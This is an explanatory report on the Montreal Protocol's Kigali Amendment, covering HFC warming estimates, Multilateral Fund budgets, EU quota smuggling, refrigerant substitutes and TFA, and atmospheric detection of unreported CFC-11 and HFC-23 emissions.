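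All these figures compare full compliance with a world in which nobody limits HFCs. *Projections of hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) emissions and the resulting global warming* (Velders et al., 2022) added a third case, in which countries kept their existing national policies without the amendment.

| Case | Warming from HFCs by 2100 | Extra warming compared with full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.28–0.44°C | 0.24–0.40°C |
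| Existing national policies only | 0.14–0.31°C | 0.10–0.27°C |
| Full compliance with the amendment | about 0.04°C | – |

The last column is a subtraction. Even the most favourable comparison falls short of 0.5°C, and the amendment adds only between a tenth and just over a quarter of a degree to what existing policies achieve. This range may understate the treaty's effect a little, because some governments and companies acted early in expectation of international limits, and the subtraction credits none of that to the treaty. Velders and colleagues found that emissions in 2017–2019 were already about 20 per cent below earlier projections, mainly because industrial and commercial refrigeration used much less HFC-143a, a strong greenhouse gas, than they had expected. No Kigali limit was in force for most of that period, but companies may have been preparing for one.

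The estimates also depend heavily on how much cooling people would have bought over the rest of the century, and which gases it would have used. According to the Secretariat's note, emissions would have risen from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050 without the amendment. The July draft also reproduces a UNEP model in which the amendment by itself cuts emissions by only 1.1 billion tonnes in 2050. The model covers only cooling, but cooling produces about nine-tenths of HFC emissions, so most of the difference must come from assumptions about what would have happened without the amendment.

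At the anniversary meeting in Kigali in November 2026, officials said that better energy efficiency could double the avoided warming to about 1°C, according to RNA News' *Global partners push to accelerate Kigali Amendment implementation to limit warming* (2026). The amendment does not require efficiency improvements, so the extra half-degree depends on national appliance standards, how countries generate electricity, and funding.

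### What the Multilateral Fund has paid for

By the amendment's tenth anniversary, the Multilateral Fund had spent or committed $295.6 million on it, according to the Fund's *US$295.6 million. Five bridges. One decade of turning commitments into cooling* (2026). That is less than a tenth of TEAP's lowest pre-Kigali estimate of the full cost of conversion. Of the main items listed below, the figure for national plans is from the October note, and the others are from the July draft.

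| Purpose | Countries or projects | Approved (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with ratification, licensing and data | 141 countries | 18.7 |
| First stage of national plans | 91 countries | 174.5 |
| Efficiency standards, training and demonstrations | 69 projects | 14.8 |
| More efficient products from manufacturers | 15 projects | 30.9 |
| Revolving fund for buyers of efficient equipment | 2 projects | 40.0 |
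| Inventories of old gas and plans for its disposal | 127 countries | 12.0 |

The national plans average about $1.9 million per country. They pay for training technicians and customs officers, rewriting safety standards, controlling imports and converting factories. UNEP's deputy head, Elizabeth Maruma Mrema, told the Kigali meeting that the plans were helping to avoid more than 78 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, allAfrica reported.

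Energy efficiency is the newer part of the Fund's work. Its executive committee set aside $20 million for it in 2022 and another $100 million in 2024, of which manufacturers have so far drawn less than a third. The Fund supports this work because a factory that is already redesigning an air conditioner for a new gas can fit a better compressor at the same time for much less than it would cost to reopen the design later. The revolving fund makes low-interest or interest-free loans to people and businesses buying equipment. Borrowers repay over eight years, and the fund lends the money to others.

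Many machines warm the climate more through the electricity they use than through the refrigerant they leak. For example, a room air conditioner might hold 1 kilogram of R-410A and use 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for twelve years, on power that emits half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The electricity would add 6 tonnes of CO2, while the gas would add about 2.1 tonnes of CO2-equivalent if it all escaped. A model with 0.8 kilograms of HFC-32 would save about 1.5 tonnes from the gas, but using a quarter more electricity would cancel that saving. Some 149 countries have efficiency rules for room air conditioners, but only 47 of them also limit the refrigerant's warming potential in those rules.

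### The $695 million agreed in November 2026

On 7 November 2026 the parties agreed on a Fund budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier periods. The previous budget, for 2024–2026, was a record $965 million, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, quoted in Climate Citizen's *Montreal Protocol continues to deliver on ozone reduction and climate* (2024).

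In its *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), TEAP had first estimated the funding need at $1.28 to $1.76 billion, which it later revised to $1.23 to $1.69 billion. The agreed budget covers 41 to 57 per cent of the revised estimate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2026) breaks down the first estimate.

| Activity, 2027–2029 | Low (US$ million) | High (US$ million) |
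|---|---|---|
| Ending HCFCs | 451 | 573 |
| Cutting HFCs, including HFC-23 and monitoring | 702–781 | 970–1,053 |
| National ozone offices and standard activities | 129 | 129 |

Developing countries must finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030, so that work can't wait. If the Fund fully funded HCFC work and national offices at TEAP's low figures, it would have $115 million left for HFCs over three years, about a sixth of the lowest estimate.

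Donors think the estimates are much too high. At talks in Bangkok in July, the United States, the EU, Canada and Japan asked for figures based on what countries actually consume. TEAP had measured the required cuts from countries' baselines, as the parties had instructed. The choice makes a large difference when baselines are far above consumption. The developing country in the earlier example has a baseline of 15.2 million tonnes and a limit of 13.7 million from 2029. Measured from the baseline, it must cut 1.5 million tonnes, and the Fund must help pay. If it consumes 11 million tonnes in 2026, it is already well within the limit. But with demand growing by 5 per cent a year it would pass the limit by 2031, and factories take years to convert, so the true need is somewhere between no cut and a cut of 1.5 million tonnes.

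TEAP also assumed that all the developing countries outside the amendment would soon join, which it admitted was optimistic. Part of the gap between its low and high figures comes from timing, because the high figure includes funding for more of the HFC work at the start. Money withheld now may therefore have to be provided later. TEAP expects that another $1.1 to $1.3 billion will be needed in 2030–2032.

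The unspent $335 million was the donors' best argument. The United States and Australia said the previous budget had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the United States called TEAP's scenarios "maximalist". The unspent money is only limited evidence of low need, because a country can need help and still be slow to write a plan or get it approved. Small countries had a separate complaint, because training customs officers and running a licensing system costs much the same whether a country imports a lot of gas or very little. Cuba said the sums for low-consuming countries were already too small for the first stage of their plans.

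Developed countries share the new contributions according to an adjusted version of the scale for the UN budget. The United States has normally been assessed at 22 per cent, which would be about $79 million of the $360 million. In Bangkok it did not oppose a replenishment but argued for a smaller one. The outcome was much closer to the donors' position than to the one held by China, Indonesia and Türkiye, which had wanted the budget to match TEAP's estimate. The Secretariat described the result as "adequate", but many delegates thought it did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). Because the treaty makes developing countries' compliance depend on effective help, a country that misses its 2029 limit could cite the shortfall in its defence.

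### How Europe's quotas work

The EU has cut HFCs further than the treaty requires, so its market best shows the effects of tight limits. The European Commission gives most of each year's shrinking quota to firms that have supplied the market before and reserves a share for newcomers. A company that wants to sell more than its quota allows must get quota from another. A 2024 law set lower totals and will end the supply of new HFCs by 2050.

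When quota is scarce, it adds to the price of a gas in proportion to the gas's warming potential. The table shows the quota cost per kilogram of each gas if the right to sell one tonne of CO2-equivalent were worth an illustrative €10.

| Refrigerant | GWP | Quota cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| R-404A, a blend used in supermarkets | 3,922 | €39.22 |
| R-410A | 2,088 | €20.88 |
| HFC-134a | 1,430 | €14.30 |
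| HFC-32 | 675 | €6.75 |
| HFO-1234yf | below 1 | less than €0.01 |

A supermarket that leaks 100 kilograms of R-404A a year would pay nearly €4,000 extra to replace the lost gas. The owner can avoid this cost by fixing the leaks or buying a system that uses another gas, and regulators don't have to know which is cheaper.

The main test came in 2018, when the quota fell from 93 to 63 per cent of the EU's baseline. Prices of the most common high-warming refrigerants rose several-fold during 2017 and 2018, with R-404A's rising most. Many buyers switched to alternatives, as intended, but the higher prices also made smuggling profitable. At the table's illustrative price, smuggling a hundred 10-kilogram cylinders of R-404A in a van would avoid about €39,000 in quota costs. The gas is legal and cheap outside Europe, and a customs officer can't tell by looking at a cylinder whether the importer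 has any quota left.

In *Doors Wide Open* (2019), the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) compared customs records with companies' own reports. It estimated that traders had illegally brought in bulk HFCs worth 16.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2018, about 16 per cent of that year's quota. Some of the mismatch could be bad paperwork, and EIA campaigns for stricter enforcement. But prices eased after 2018 even though the quota stayed tight. Illegal gas reaching the market could explain that, as could buyers switching quickly to substitutes. The problem has lasted, and EIA was still presenting its European investigations when the treaty's parties met in November 2025.

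Smuggling on that scale weakens the quota but does not make it ineffective. If illegal gas added another 16 per cent to the EU's reported consumption in 2024, the total would be about 32 per cent of baseline instead of 28, still far below the treaty's limit of 60. Firms that paid for quota or new equipment lose most, because they must compete with smugglers.

Scarcity has also made used HFCs worth reclaiming. European companies reclaimed 2,086 tonnes in 2024, as much by weight as the EU's factories made that year, though only about 5 per cent of total supply.

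Poorer countries will face the same temptation as their own limits tighten. In 2026 African governments proposed that the Secretariat report on ways to fight illegal trade and look into free software for import licences. Canada, the EU and others made a similar proposal. Governments at the November meeting could not agree on either. According to EcoPortal, they disagreed partly over whether the Secretariat should write full reports covering online marketplaces.

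### Which substitutes work where

There is no single replacement for HFCs. Engineers have to weigh warming potential against flammability, toxicity, pressure, efficiency and price, and the balance differs from one machine to the next.

| Use | Main substitutes | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Household refrigerators | Isobutane | Little; it is already dominant |
| Small shop refrigerators and freezers | Propane, isobutane | Limits on the flammable charge |
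| Supermarket systems | Carbon dioxide | High pressure, cost, shortage of trained technicians |
| Cold stores and food factories | Ammonia | Toxicity |
| Room air conditioners | HFC-32, propane in smaller units | HFC-32 is itself limited; propane needs new safety rules |
| Large air conditioners | HFC-32, blends of HFCs and HFOs | Mild flammability, building codes |
| Refrigerated lorries | Blends of HFCs and HFOs | Vibration, wide temperature range, few repair shops |
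| Insulating foam | HFOs, hydrocarbons | Price, fire safety in small factories |
| Asthma inhalers | HFC-152a, an HFO | Medical approval, price for patients |

Flammability matters more in large machines because they hold more gas. Propane can burn once air contains about 38 grams of it per cubic metre. Reaching that level throughout a room of 30 cubic metres takes more than a kilogram, and a small shop freezer holds much less. Regulators set the limit for each machine well below the amount needed to reach that level throughout a room, because leaking propane is heavier than air and collects near the floor. A big office system can hold many kilograms, all of which might escape into one room, so builders need leak detectors and ventilation or a less flammable gas.

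Carbon dioxide, by contrast, was long considered a poor choice for hot countries, because systems that use it lose efficiency when the outdoor air is too warm for the gas to condense. Manufacturers have reduced the loss with extra compressors and with ejectors, devices that recover some of the energy in the high-pressure gas. Supermarkets in Europe and Japan now use carbon dioxide widely. In developing countries, its spread depends on whether anyone nearby can repair the systems.

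Some of the substitutes have a low warming effect only in comparison with the gases they replace. The draft note lists R-448A and R-449A as "lower-GWP" blends for large commercial refrigeration, but each has a global warming potential of about 1,400, about the same as HFC-134a. The parties have not agreed on a definition of a low-warming gas. Blends like these help a country meet its limits in the 2020s but will use up scarce quota in the 2030s.

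Price is still a serious obstacle to using the newest gases. In developed countries, more than 90 per cent of foam production has moved to lower-warming alternatives, while many developing countries continue to use HFC-245fa because HFOs cost too much. Argentina complained in Bangkok that Latin America had only one supplier of the chemicals used to make foam. India said patents were a barrier to making inhalers with the new propellants, the same objection it had made about CFC substitutes in 1990. The first inhaler to use an HFO is already on sale in Britain.

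### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

HFOs warm the climate so little because they break down within days, and the dispute over them is about the chemicals this produces. In the air, HFO-1234yf reacts with hydroxyl, a short-lived molecule that breaks down many pollutants. The reaction produces trifluoroacetyl fluoride, which dissolves in cloud droplets and becomes trifluoroacetic acid, or TFA. Rain carries the acid to the ground. No known natural process breaks it down at a significant rate, so it builds up in water and plants.

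Almost all HFO-1234yf breaks down into TFA. The two molecules weigh nearly the same, so a tonne of the refrigerant yields about a tonne of TFA. HFO-1234yf replaces HFC-134a in cars. Only 7 to 20 per cent of HFC-134a molecules produce TFA, so a tonne yields 80 to 220 kilograms. HFC-134a lasts long enough to spread its TFA around the globe, while more of the TFA from HFO-1234yf falls in the regions where people use the refrigerant.

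Both sides accept this chemistry but disagree about whether the acid does harm at the levels people will encounter. The treaty's panel on environmental effects has judged the risk from refrigerants to be negligible for the coming decades, because concentrations remain far below those that have harmed organisms in tests. But German authorities have proposed, based on animal studies, that the EU classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. TFA also comes from pesticides and medicines. Critics of HFOs mainly emphasize that TFA persists. If a later study found harm at lower doses, governments could stop the emissions but could not practically remove the acid already in rivers and groundwater.

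Under the broader definitions, TFA also belongs to the PFAS, a family of thousands of fluorinated substances often called "forever chemicals". Delegates at the 2025 meeting heard that nearly a third of the gases that the Montreal Protocol controls can be classed as PFAS (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). In Bangkok, TEAP objected to treating all PFAS alike. It said many people wrongly assume that every PFAS is as toxic, and builds up in the body as readily, as the two best-known ones, which are not used in cooling. TEAP calls itself "policy neutral", but its members include experts from the industries concerned, and it was asking regulators to distinguish between individual chemicals, which would suit makers of HFOs. It also said it was still weighing the evidence on TFA's toxicity.

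TFA continues a pattern in which each new family of synthetic refrigerants has eased the main problem of the last but created another. These problems have not been equally bad, and the harm from TFA is much less certain than the harm from CFCs was by 1988. Propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide also have drawbacks, but engineers have known about them for more than a century, which is an argument for using these substitutes wherever they can be made safe.

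The treaty is also poorly suited to dealing with this side effect. HFOs are not on its lists of controlled substances, and the arguments that let the parties add HFCs would be hard to extend to TFA, which does not harm the ozone layer or the climate. Chemical regulators will probably decide how to handle it, above all in the EU, which is preparing restrictions on PFAS with possible exemptions for critical uses.

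Uncertainty about those restrictions is already holding up a possible replacement for halon 1301, a powerful ozone-depleting gas that aircraft still carry to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. Parties stopped making halon 1301 for this purpose long ago, and TEAP expects recycled stocks to run out in about 2035, although aircraft now in production will need it for another fifty years. The possible replacement, 2-BTP, may count as a PFAS. The aviation industry has told TEAP's experts that it will not commit to 2-BTP until it knows whether regulators will allow the chemical for the next 12 to 25 years.

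## Emissions that national reports missed, 2018 to 2026

Governments reported the recent fall in HFC consumption to the Ozone Secretariat, which has no inspectors to check their figures. Scientists can test some of these reports by measuring how much of a gas is in the air. For CFC-11 and HFC-23, they found thousands of tonnes of emissions a year that governments had not reported. Much of the excess CFC-11 came from eastern China. CFC-11 emissions fell sharply within about a year of the discovery, but most of the excess HFC-23 emissions continue.

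### Adding up reports and measuring the air

A bottom-up estimate adds the emissions that factories report to estimated leaks from equipment, foam and waste. The total can be wrong even if everyone reports honestly. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* compares estimates for HCFC-141b, a gas used to make insulating foam. One bottom-up study projected that China's emissions would peak at 26,000 tonnes in 2018, but air measurements put them at 15,000 tonnes, plus or minus 2,000, in 2017. The bottom-up figure depends on assumptions about when people scrap old refrigerators and how much gas then escapes from the foam.

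A top-down estimate starts with the atmosphere. A year's emissions must equal the increase in the amount of gas in the air plus the amount that natural processes destroyed that year:

E = ΔB + B/τ

E is emissions, B is the amount of gas in the atmosphere, ΔB is the change in that amount over the year, and τ is the gas's average lifetime in years.

HFC-23 is a simple example because it lasts about 228 years in the atmosphere. Its average concentration was 36.8 parts per trillion (ppt) in 2023, up 0.97 ppt in a year, according to *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, a report by the treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025). Each ppt of HFC-23 across the whole atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes.

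| Step | Calculation | Tonnes in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the atmosphere | 0.97 × 12,400 | 12,000 |
| Natural destruction | 36.8 × 12,400 ÷ 228 | 2,000 |
| Emissions | 12,000 + 2,000 | 14,000 |

The panel's scientists used a model that divides the atmosphere into twelve boxes and got almost the same total, 14,200 tonnes, plus or minus 700. Most of this total comes from the measured increase, so the gas's exact lifetime has little effect on it. Assuming a lifetime of 200 years would add less than 300 tonnes.

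CFC-11 emissions are harder to estimate from the atmosphere because the gas lasts only about 50 years, and natural processes remove about 2 per cent of it annually, as the Associated Press (2018) reported. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and the total falls by 40,000 tonnes in a year. If natural processes removed 2 per cent, or 100,000 tonnes, emissions were 60,000 tonnes. If they removed only 1.8 per cent, or 90,000 tonnes, emissions were 50,000 tonnes. A small change in the circulation that carries CFC-11 up to the stratosphere, where sunlight destroys it, can therefore look like a change in emissions.

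### How a station narrows down the source

Scientists take the samples for global totals at remote sites, where winds have already mixed the air. They can also use these samples to tell roughly where a gas was released. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a gas released mainly in the north is more concentrated there. The concentration of HFC-23 was 1.40 ppt higher in the north than in the south in 2019, and 1.13 ppt higher in 2023. This difference points to northern sources, and its decline fits the fall in estimated emissions over those years.

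To trace emissions to a region, scientists need a station downwind of it that samples the air many times a day. The most useful one for both gases has been Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju. Its instruments record the background level when clean air arrives from the ocean, and higher levels when the wind has crossed industrial parts of China, Korea or Japan. Scientists use weather models to trace the path of each air sample over the previous days, then calculate which pattern of emissions best explains all the higher readings.

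The method can trace emissions to a province or a group of provinces, but seldom to a single factory. It also misses emissions that the wind carries elsewhere. Gosan's readings cover eastern China well but not the west, and nobody knows what share of China's HFC-23 emissions reaches the station.

### CFC-11: a banned gas that came back

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Countries had to stop producing it for such uses by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam still leaked tens of thousands of tonnes a year, which was legal, and scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as the foam aged.

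Measurements at twelve remote sites showed that the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen only half as fast after 2012 as before. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, or about a quarter. Their more detailed simulations confirmed a rise, but suggested that changes in the stratosphere might account for up to half of the calculated increase. They concluded that the extra gas did not appear to come from old stocks, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

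In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that foam makers in several Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China's government inspected more than a thousand companies and found some illegal production and use, but the amounts it seized were tiny compared with the scientists' estimate.

Stronger evidence about the location came in May 2019 from measurements at Gosan and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Scientists calculated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes (plus or minus 3,000) more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. Too few stations covered other regions to tell whether the rest came from elsewhere in China or from other countries.

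By then emissions were already falling. The global total dropped by 18,000 tonnes (plus or minus 6,000) between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, roughly its level before the rise. Eastern China's emissions also returned to their earlier level. Foam releases its gas over decades, so new production must have fallen steeply to cause such a sudden drop. The timing suggests that publicity and inspections caused it, though air samples cannot show why a factory stopped. The United Nations' 2022 ozone assessment confirmed the decline and traced the emissions mainly to factories in north-eastern China, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023).

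By the start of 2020, the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 held in foam and other products. This gas will do further damage as it escapes. The range is wide because scientists measured only the gas that had already escaped. The smaller the share that foam makers released while making the foam, the higher total production must have been, and the more gas remains in the foam.

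### HFC-23: destruction that the air does not confirm

From 1995 to 2014, national reports and air measurements of HFC-23 emissions differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year, including the years when factories destroyed the gas to earn carbon credits. A larger gap appeared in 2015 and grew to about 15,000 tonnes a year within five years. Over the same period, a few developing countries reported that they were destroying or reusing over 15,000 tonnes a year more than before. Global emissions should have fallen steeply if those reports were correct, but they rose to a record 16,900 tonnes a year in 2018–2019.

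Emissions have declined somewhat since then but were still about 14,000 tonnes in 2024, plus or minus 1,000. That figure comes from TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), which drew on the new ozone assessment before its publication. Only the assessment's executive summary has been published so far, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

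Governments reported 1,003 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions from HCFC and HFC factories in 2024. TEAP estimated that other known sources, such as the manufacture of non-stick plastics, released another 500 to 2,500 tonnes. That leaves about 10,000 tonnes a year unaccounted for, equivalent to 148 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The table compares reported emissions with air measurements for 2023. The reports cover only HCFC and HFC factories, while the measurements cover every source, so some difference is normal.

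| Area | Reported emissions (tonnes) | Emissions calculated from air samples (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 959 | 14,200 ± 700 |
| China | 902 | 5,600 ± 700 (eastern China only) |
| South Korea | 0 | 230 ± 20 |
| Japan | 0.04 | 100 ± 70 (western Japan only) |
| North Korea | 8 | 10 ± 10 |

Eastern China alone accounts for about 40 per cent of the global gap. Some richer countries also emit more than they report, though the quantities are far smaller. Seven countries in north-western Europe emitted about 150 tonnes, against roughly 20 in their latest reports to the climate treaty. Australia, by contrast, reported about twice what the measurements showed.

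The regional estimates add up to 6,100 tonnes, so scientists cannot say where the other 8,100 came from. They have no recent estimates for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States. But those five countries reported only about 7 per cent of the HFC-23 that factories generated in 2023, or some 1,700 tonnes. Even if they had released all of it, most of the 8,100 tonnes would remain unexplained. The rest must have come from parts of China that Gosan's readings do not cover, from factories that generated more HFC-23 than governments reported, or from sources nobody has identified.

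### Rival explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that factories destroy less HFC-23 than they report. The gap opened just as reported destruction rose, and TEAP found no new source or change in manufacturing since 2015 that could explain it. Governments reported that factories generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024 and released 4 per cent of it. If the unexplained emissions came from the same factories, the factories released about half of the HFC-23 they generated.

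Some of the destruction that developing countries reported seems to have been real, because between 2015 and 2019 it exceeded the gap by an average of about 4,000 tonnes a year. Since 2019 the gap has narrowed while reported destruction has continued to rise. Factories may have become better at destroying HFC-23 after the Kigali requirement to do so took effect, or an unknown source may have shrunk.

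Factories can destroy HFC-23. In 2024 a team led by the Swiss research institute Empa published a test at a plant in the Netherlands that makes fluorinated plastics. The researchers released a known quantity of a harmless tracer gas at the plant and measured both the tracer and HFC-23 at a mast downwind. For example, if they released 1 kilogram of tracer an hour and the plume contained twice as much HFC-23 as tracer by weight, the plant was emitting 2 kilograms of HFC-23 an hour. The plant's controls kept emissions very low. Researchers could check other factories the same way if the owners or governments allow it.

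An overlooked source could still explain part of the 10,000-tonne gap. Plants that turn HCFC-22 into plastics may release 100 to 1,000 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, a range TEAP lacked the data to narrow. But TEAP concluded that errors in its estimates for known sources were unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some HFCs and HFOs also form HFC-23 as they break down in the air, but too little to close the gap. After new laboratory experiments, Montzka and colleagues put the total below 215 tonnes a year, half the previous upper limit. Measurement error is also too small, at less than a tenth of the gap.

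Governments also calculate their figures differently, and TEAP could not explain why average emissions per plant varied so much between countries. China reported about 41 tonnes per plant in 2024, the United States about 6, and the European Union less than half a tonne. India has reported exactly zero. Plant size explains some of the variation, but zero is hard to believe for plants whose valves and pipes can leak.

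### What air measurements can verify

HFC-23 is unusually easy to check because factories release it as they make it. Most other HFCs escape long after they count as consumption, so air samples can't show whether a country exceeded its limit last year. Air samples also reveal little about smuggling. Gas smuggled into Europe warms the climate as much as legal gas, and scientists can't tell the two apart once they escape.

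Small violations are hard to detect too. If the factory in the earlier example vented all 300 tonnes of its HFC-23, the increase would be smaller than the margin of error in estimates of world emissions. The method works best for large violations that last several years, and even then it is slow. Scientists published the CFC-11 finding about six years after emissions began to rise.

Measurements can also expose weaknesses in the treaty's rules. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the treaty does not limit gases that factories turn entirely into other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. TEAP now assumes that 3.6 per cent of the HFC-23 used in this way escapes, and those emissions may not break any rule.

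### What the parties did about it

The CFC-11 evidence led to action largely because the rule was simple. Making new CFC-11 for foam was illegal under both the treaty and Chinese law, so China's government had no legal use to defend. It could act against the companies breaking the law, and the other parties did not have to penalise China.

The HFC-23 duty is much harder to enforce. The treaty requires factories to destroy the gas only "to the extent practicable". The Multilateral Fund's projects interpret this as a limit of 0.1 per cent of HCFC-22 production, while the emissions in the air equal 1.1 per cent. But that limit is not in the treaty, and an estimate for eastern China does not show which plant exceeded it or why. The parties could threaten trade penalties, but for HFCs these will have little effect before 2033, and cutting off trade with the largest producer would hurt many of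 the countries that buy from it.

The parties have therefore asked for more information. How to deal with the gap was one of the more contentious issues at their November 2025 meeting, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They invited governments to explain their methods and examine their own emissions, but only China, the EU, Peru and Russia sent further information. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties encouraged countries to share emission estimates derived from air measurements and asked the scientific panel for more analysis, the Ozone Secretariat reported. Sharing is voluntary, so a government that wants to hide emissions can decline.

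New monitoring stations would give outsiders their own evidence of emissions. Several regions have no stations, as NRDC pointed out in 2024. That year, the parties set aside $400,000 for initial work on possible sites. The Secretariat and an advisory committee then assessed ten locations, according to EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions*. In 2025 the parties asked the Multilateral Fund to consider paying for pilot projects, and by July 2026 officials had begun informal talks with possible hosts.

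The November 2026 meeting nevertheless ended without a decision on stations. Governments acknowledged the need for them but could not agree on how host countries would operate them. They had also discussed who would pay, who could use the data and who would be liable if something went wrong. A host has reason to be careful, since its station may produce the first evidence against its own factories. Measurements from South Korea's station have revealed unreported emissions in South Korea as well as in China.

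The proposals on illegal trade also stalled. Negotiators had broadly agreed in July that licensing systems were central to preventing such trade, according to Refindustry's *EIA flags illegal refrigerant trade risks ahead of MOP38* (2026), but the parties could not agree even on voluntary tools and postponed the matter to 2027.

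## Why states accepted binding cuts: treaty design, low cost or visible harm

In 2016, governments accepted binding cuts in HFCs. Ten years later, they could not agree even on voluntary tools against smuggling. Scholars have tried to explain such commitments since the first ozone controls. Some credit the treaty's penalties and payments. Others point to the low cost of the cuts, the interests of a few chemical companies, the work of expert panels, or agreement among scientists and alarm among the public. Most of these factors were present for CFCs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists an easily explained danger, strong scientific consensus, reasonable substitutes and favourable costs as reasons for the Montreal Protocol's success. To tell which factors mattered, we need cases in which some were missing.

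### Penalties, payments and permanent cuts

Barrett argues that a climate treaty has to attract nearly all countries, make them comply and require large emissions cuts, all at once. Almost every state joined the UNFCCC and complied with it, because it did not require them to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol did require cuts, and the United States stayed out. Canada joined and promised to emit 6 per cent less than in 1990, but by 2005 it was emitting 25 per cent more.

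Kyoto had a penalty for countries that exceeded their limits, but they could escape it. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it also had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could demand a limit 130 tonnes higher and lose nothing. Under the Montreal Protocol, other countries impose the penalty by refusing to trade. Barrett also credits the protocol's limits on consumption as well as production, its payments to poor countries, and its requirement that rich and poor countries all eventually make cuts. The cuts are also permanent, while Kyoto's first targets covered only five years. A company planning a power station that will run for forty years can largely ignore a five-year target.

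In 2008, Barrett suggested that a separate agreement modelled on the Montreal Protocol could have controlled HFCs better than Kyoto did. Governments tried almost the same thing eight years later, but they did it by amending the Montreal Protocol itself, which Barrett had thought could not regulate HFCs because they do not deplete ozone. His early suggestion still counts in his favour, since most explanations of the ozone treaty came after the event. But he conceded in a footnote that conditions for protecting the ozone layer had been "unusually favourable", partly because substitutes cost little. Many HFC cuts were cheap too, so Kigali fits both his theory and the simpler one that governments solve problems when the solutions are cheap.

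The statistical evidence on the trade bans is mixed. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg found little sign that countries' decisions to ratify the Montreal Protocol depended on one another. According to Dugoua's summary in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), Wagner later studied the same decisions with a model in which membership becomes more valuable over time, and argued that the trade measures promoted full participation. Kigali's ban has the further weakness of starting only in 2033. The clearest sign of its influence is the debate in the US Senate.

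The evidence that the payments mattered is stronger, because developing countries openly asked for them and joined after they got them. By April 2026 Congress had halted American contributions to the Multilateral Fund, historically about a quarter of its income, according to *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026). This may provide a harder test, because if payments are what keep poorer countries in compliance, a lasting shortfall should lead some of them to miss their limits from 2029.

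### What the two treaties were worth to the United States

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, gives less weight to enforcement. He argues that the fate of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols depended largely on the United States, which acted on its own costs and benefits. He compares a 1980s EPA analysis of the Montreal Protocol with estimates for Kyoto by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The last column of the table divides the benefits he reports by the costs.

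| | Benefits to the US ($ billion) | Costs to the US ($ billion) | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 | $170 |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | $65 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 | 4 cents |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | 0 |

(The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.)

On these numbers the United States had no free-rider problem over CFCs, since it would have gained by cutting them even if nobody else did. Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFCs fell by half. The value of such distant benefits depends heavily on how much weight the analyst gives to the future. At a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, $100 of benefit a century away is worth about $14 today, and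 at 5 per cent it is worth 76 cents. The EPA used a low rate, but even if 95 per cent of the benefits disappeared, the other $179 billion would be more than eight times the cost.

Sunstein argues that senators had a rough sense of the balance, not that they read these tables, and that they took the companies' mild opposition as a sign that the cost was low. In the journal issue that reprinted his article, Magraw (2008), in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, objected that the comparison plays down real differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The estimates for Kyoto were contested. Sunstein himself cites forecasts for the average American household ranging from about $70 a year in extra energy bills to an overall cost of $2,700.

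A larger problem with using these figures against Barrett is that Kyoto's benefits look tiny partly because of the treaty's design, which set shallow cuts and left China and India without limits. A treaty that also limited emissions from the large developing countries would have been worth more to the United States, so the $12 billion figure depends on how the treaty was designed as well as on the problem it addressed.

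The EPA's projections for the ozone layer also show how much the United States needed other countries.

| | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| Cuts by the US alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

American cuts alone would only have delayed the damage, because other countries' use of CFCs was growing. Self-interest can explain why the United States wanted a treaty, but not why China and India joined one. Sunstein accepts that they needed payments to join, and suggests that countries whose people mostly have dark skin, and so a lower risk of skin cancer, had less to gain.

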